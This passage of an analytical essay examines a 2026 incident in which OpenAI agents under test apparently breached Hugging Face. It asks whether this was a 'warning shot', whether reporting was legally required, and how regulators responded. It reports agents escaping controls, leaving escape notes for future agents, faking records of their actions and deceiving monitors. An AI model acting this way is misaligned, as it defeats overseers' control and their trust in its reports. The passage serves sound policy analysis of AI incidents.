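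Under Kokotajlo's definition, the breach was a warning shot if it made more than half of the relevant sceptics substantially more worried about existential risk. Quotations from politicians and researchers can't establish that, because the people reporters call are not a sample of sceptics. The IST survey closed too early to help. Higgins recalls that the breach at first seemed as if it could end the debate with sceptics, but he was still a sceptic three months later. The breach has a stronger claim to be a warning shot under AISafety.info's looser definition, which requires greatly increased concern. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes growing concern in Washington that AI programs could elude human control, though some of the worried senators may have been thinking more about hospitals and banks than about existential risk.

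The breach qualifies as a warning shot most easily under definitions based on action, since it led to inquiries, a lawsuit and a pause in training. It prompted these responses without being especially visceral, which is one of eight criteria for an effective warning proposed by researchers who want a halt to AI development. It met two of the others, since it was sudden and nobody doubted for long that AI was responsible.

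### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Booth reports that OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the breach. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law think tank, told him that California and New York had set the reporting threshold so high that companies will report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote that the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure but that the final version lets companies hide such events.

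Applying California's four clauses to the breach supports Arnold, though one is doubtful. Nobody was killed or injured and no catastrophic risk had materialized, so the only clause that might apply is the one on a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

Lawyers could dispute whether the breach involved deception as the law defines it. The agents got round controls, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. These were small trials, however, and usually targeted the scorer. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, as the law defines it. It would be awkward for OpenAI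 to deny this after calling the breach a warning shot for the world, although a company that wanted to stay silent would not have used that phrase.

The European Union's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it probably would not cover a break-in with such limited effects. Two definitions without legal force do cover the breach. It easily fits the OECD's definition of an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues would have placed it directly at the highest level, as a loss of control.

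### Who acted, and for what reasons

By 26 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said it was using the time to secure its research systems and collect evidence that its models were aligned. It cited both the breach and the abilities of its forthcoming model Astra as reasons for tightening safeguards.

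Fifteen state attorneys general also acted early, demanding records from OpenAI and criticising how loosely it had run the test, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. They were alarmed by reports that agents had left notes telling future agents how to escape the company's constraints. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which was for internal use only. The mistake hardly affects the demand, because a state can want the records of a break-in whether or not the model responsible had been released.

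Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the leadership's decisions reckless and used recent warnings about existential risk to support his case. Hawley comes closest among these officials to acting on the risk conclusion, but an inquiry into reckless management would have made sense without it.

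California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November, claiming that the company had misled the public about safety and become a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

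| When, in 2026 | Response | Reasons given | Depends on the risk conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 August | OpenAI pauses some training | Securing its systems and checking that models are aligned | No, though fear of losing control plays a part |
| August | Fifteen attorneys general demand records | Loose testing and missing safeguards | No |
| 9 September | Hawley opens an inquiry | Reckless leadership, supported by warnings of existential risk | Partly |
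| October and November | California subpoenas OpenAI, then sues | Misleading claims about safety, unauthorised access and danger to the public | No |

The table is good evidence for practical independence. Most of these people could justify their actions on grounds of security, honesty or the law, and the one who took the strongest action said he did not accept the rogue-AI story. They didn't need to agree about catastrophe, or even about what to call the event, in order to act.

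Still, Bonta's case relies more on the alarmed reading than his statement suggests. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his complaint describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors". Someone who feared misalignment could have written the same list. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. To win on that point, the state has to rely on a theory of how these models behave, though it does not have to claim that they could end humanity.

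People who agree for different reasons also tend to agree on a narrow remedy. California wants a court to make OpenAI test its models securely, monitor them and give up any profits from unsafe practices. Those demands would not slow the development of more capable AI, provided that companies contain it more securely. The fines the state is seeking also look small, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to as one violation by each of the two companies named in the suit, the total would be about $400,000. A court could count violations very differently, and the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

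According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the 80 incidents when the state sued. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and the allegations remain untested. But if the number is roughly right, researchers who used public reports to judge whether breakouts were becoming more common saw only about a third of the cases. A trigger based on an abnormal rise in breakouts would need the full count.

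OpenAI now has a rule that when its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need to agree on what the agent wanted or what its behaviour implies about future systems. The escape on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rule, may have been an early test of it. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, the response took about four times as long as the rule allows.
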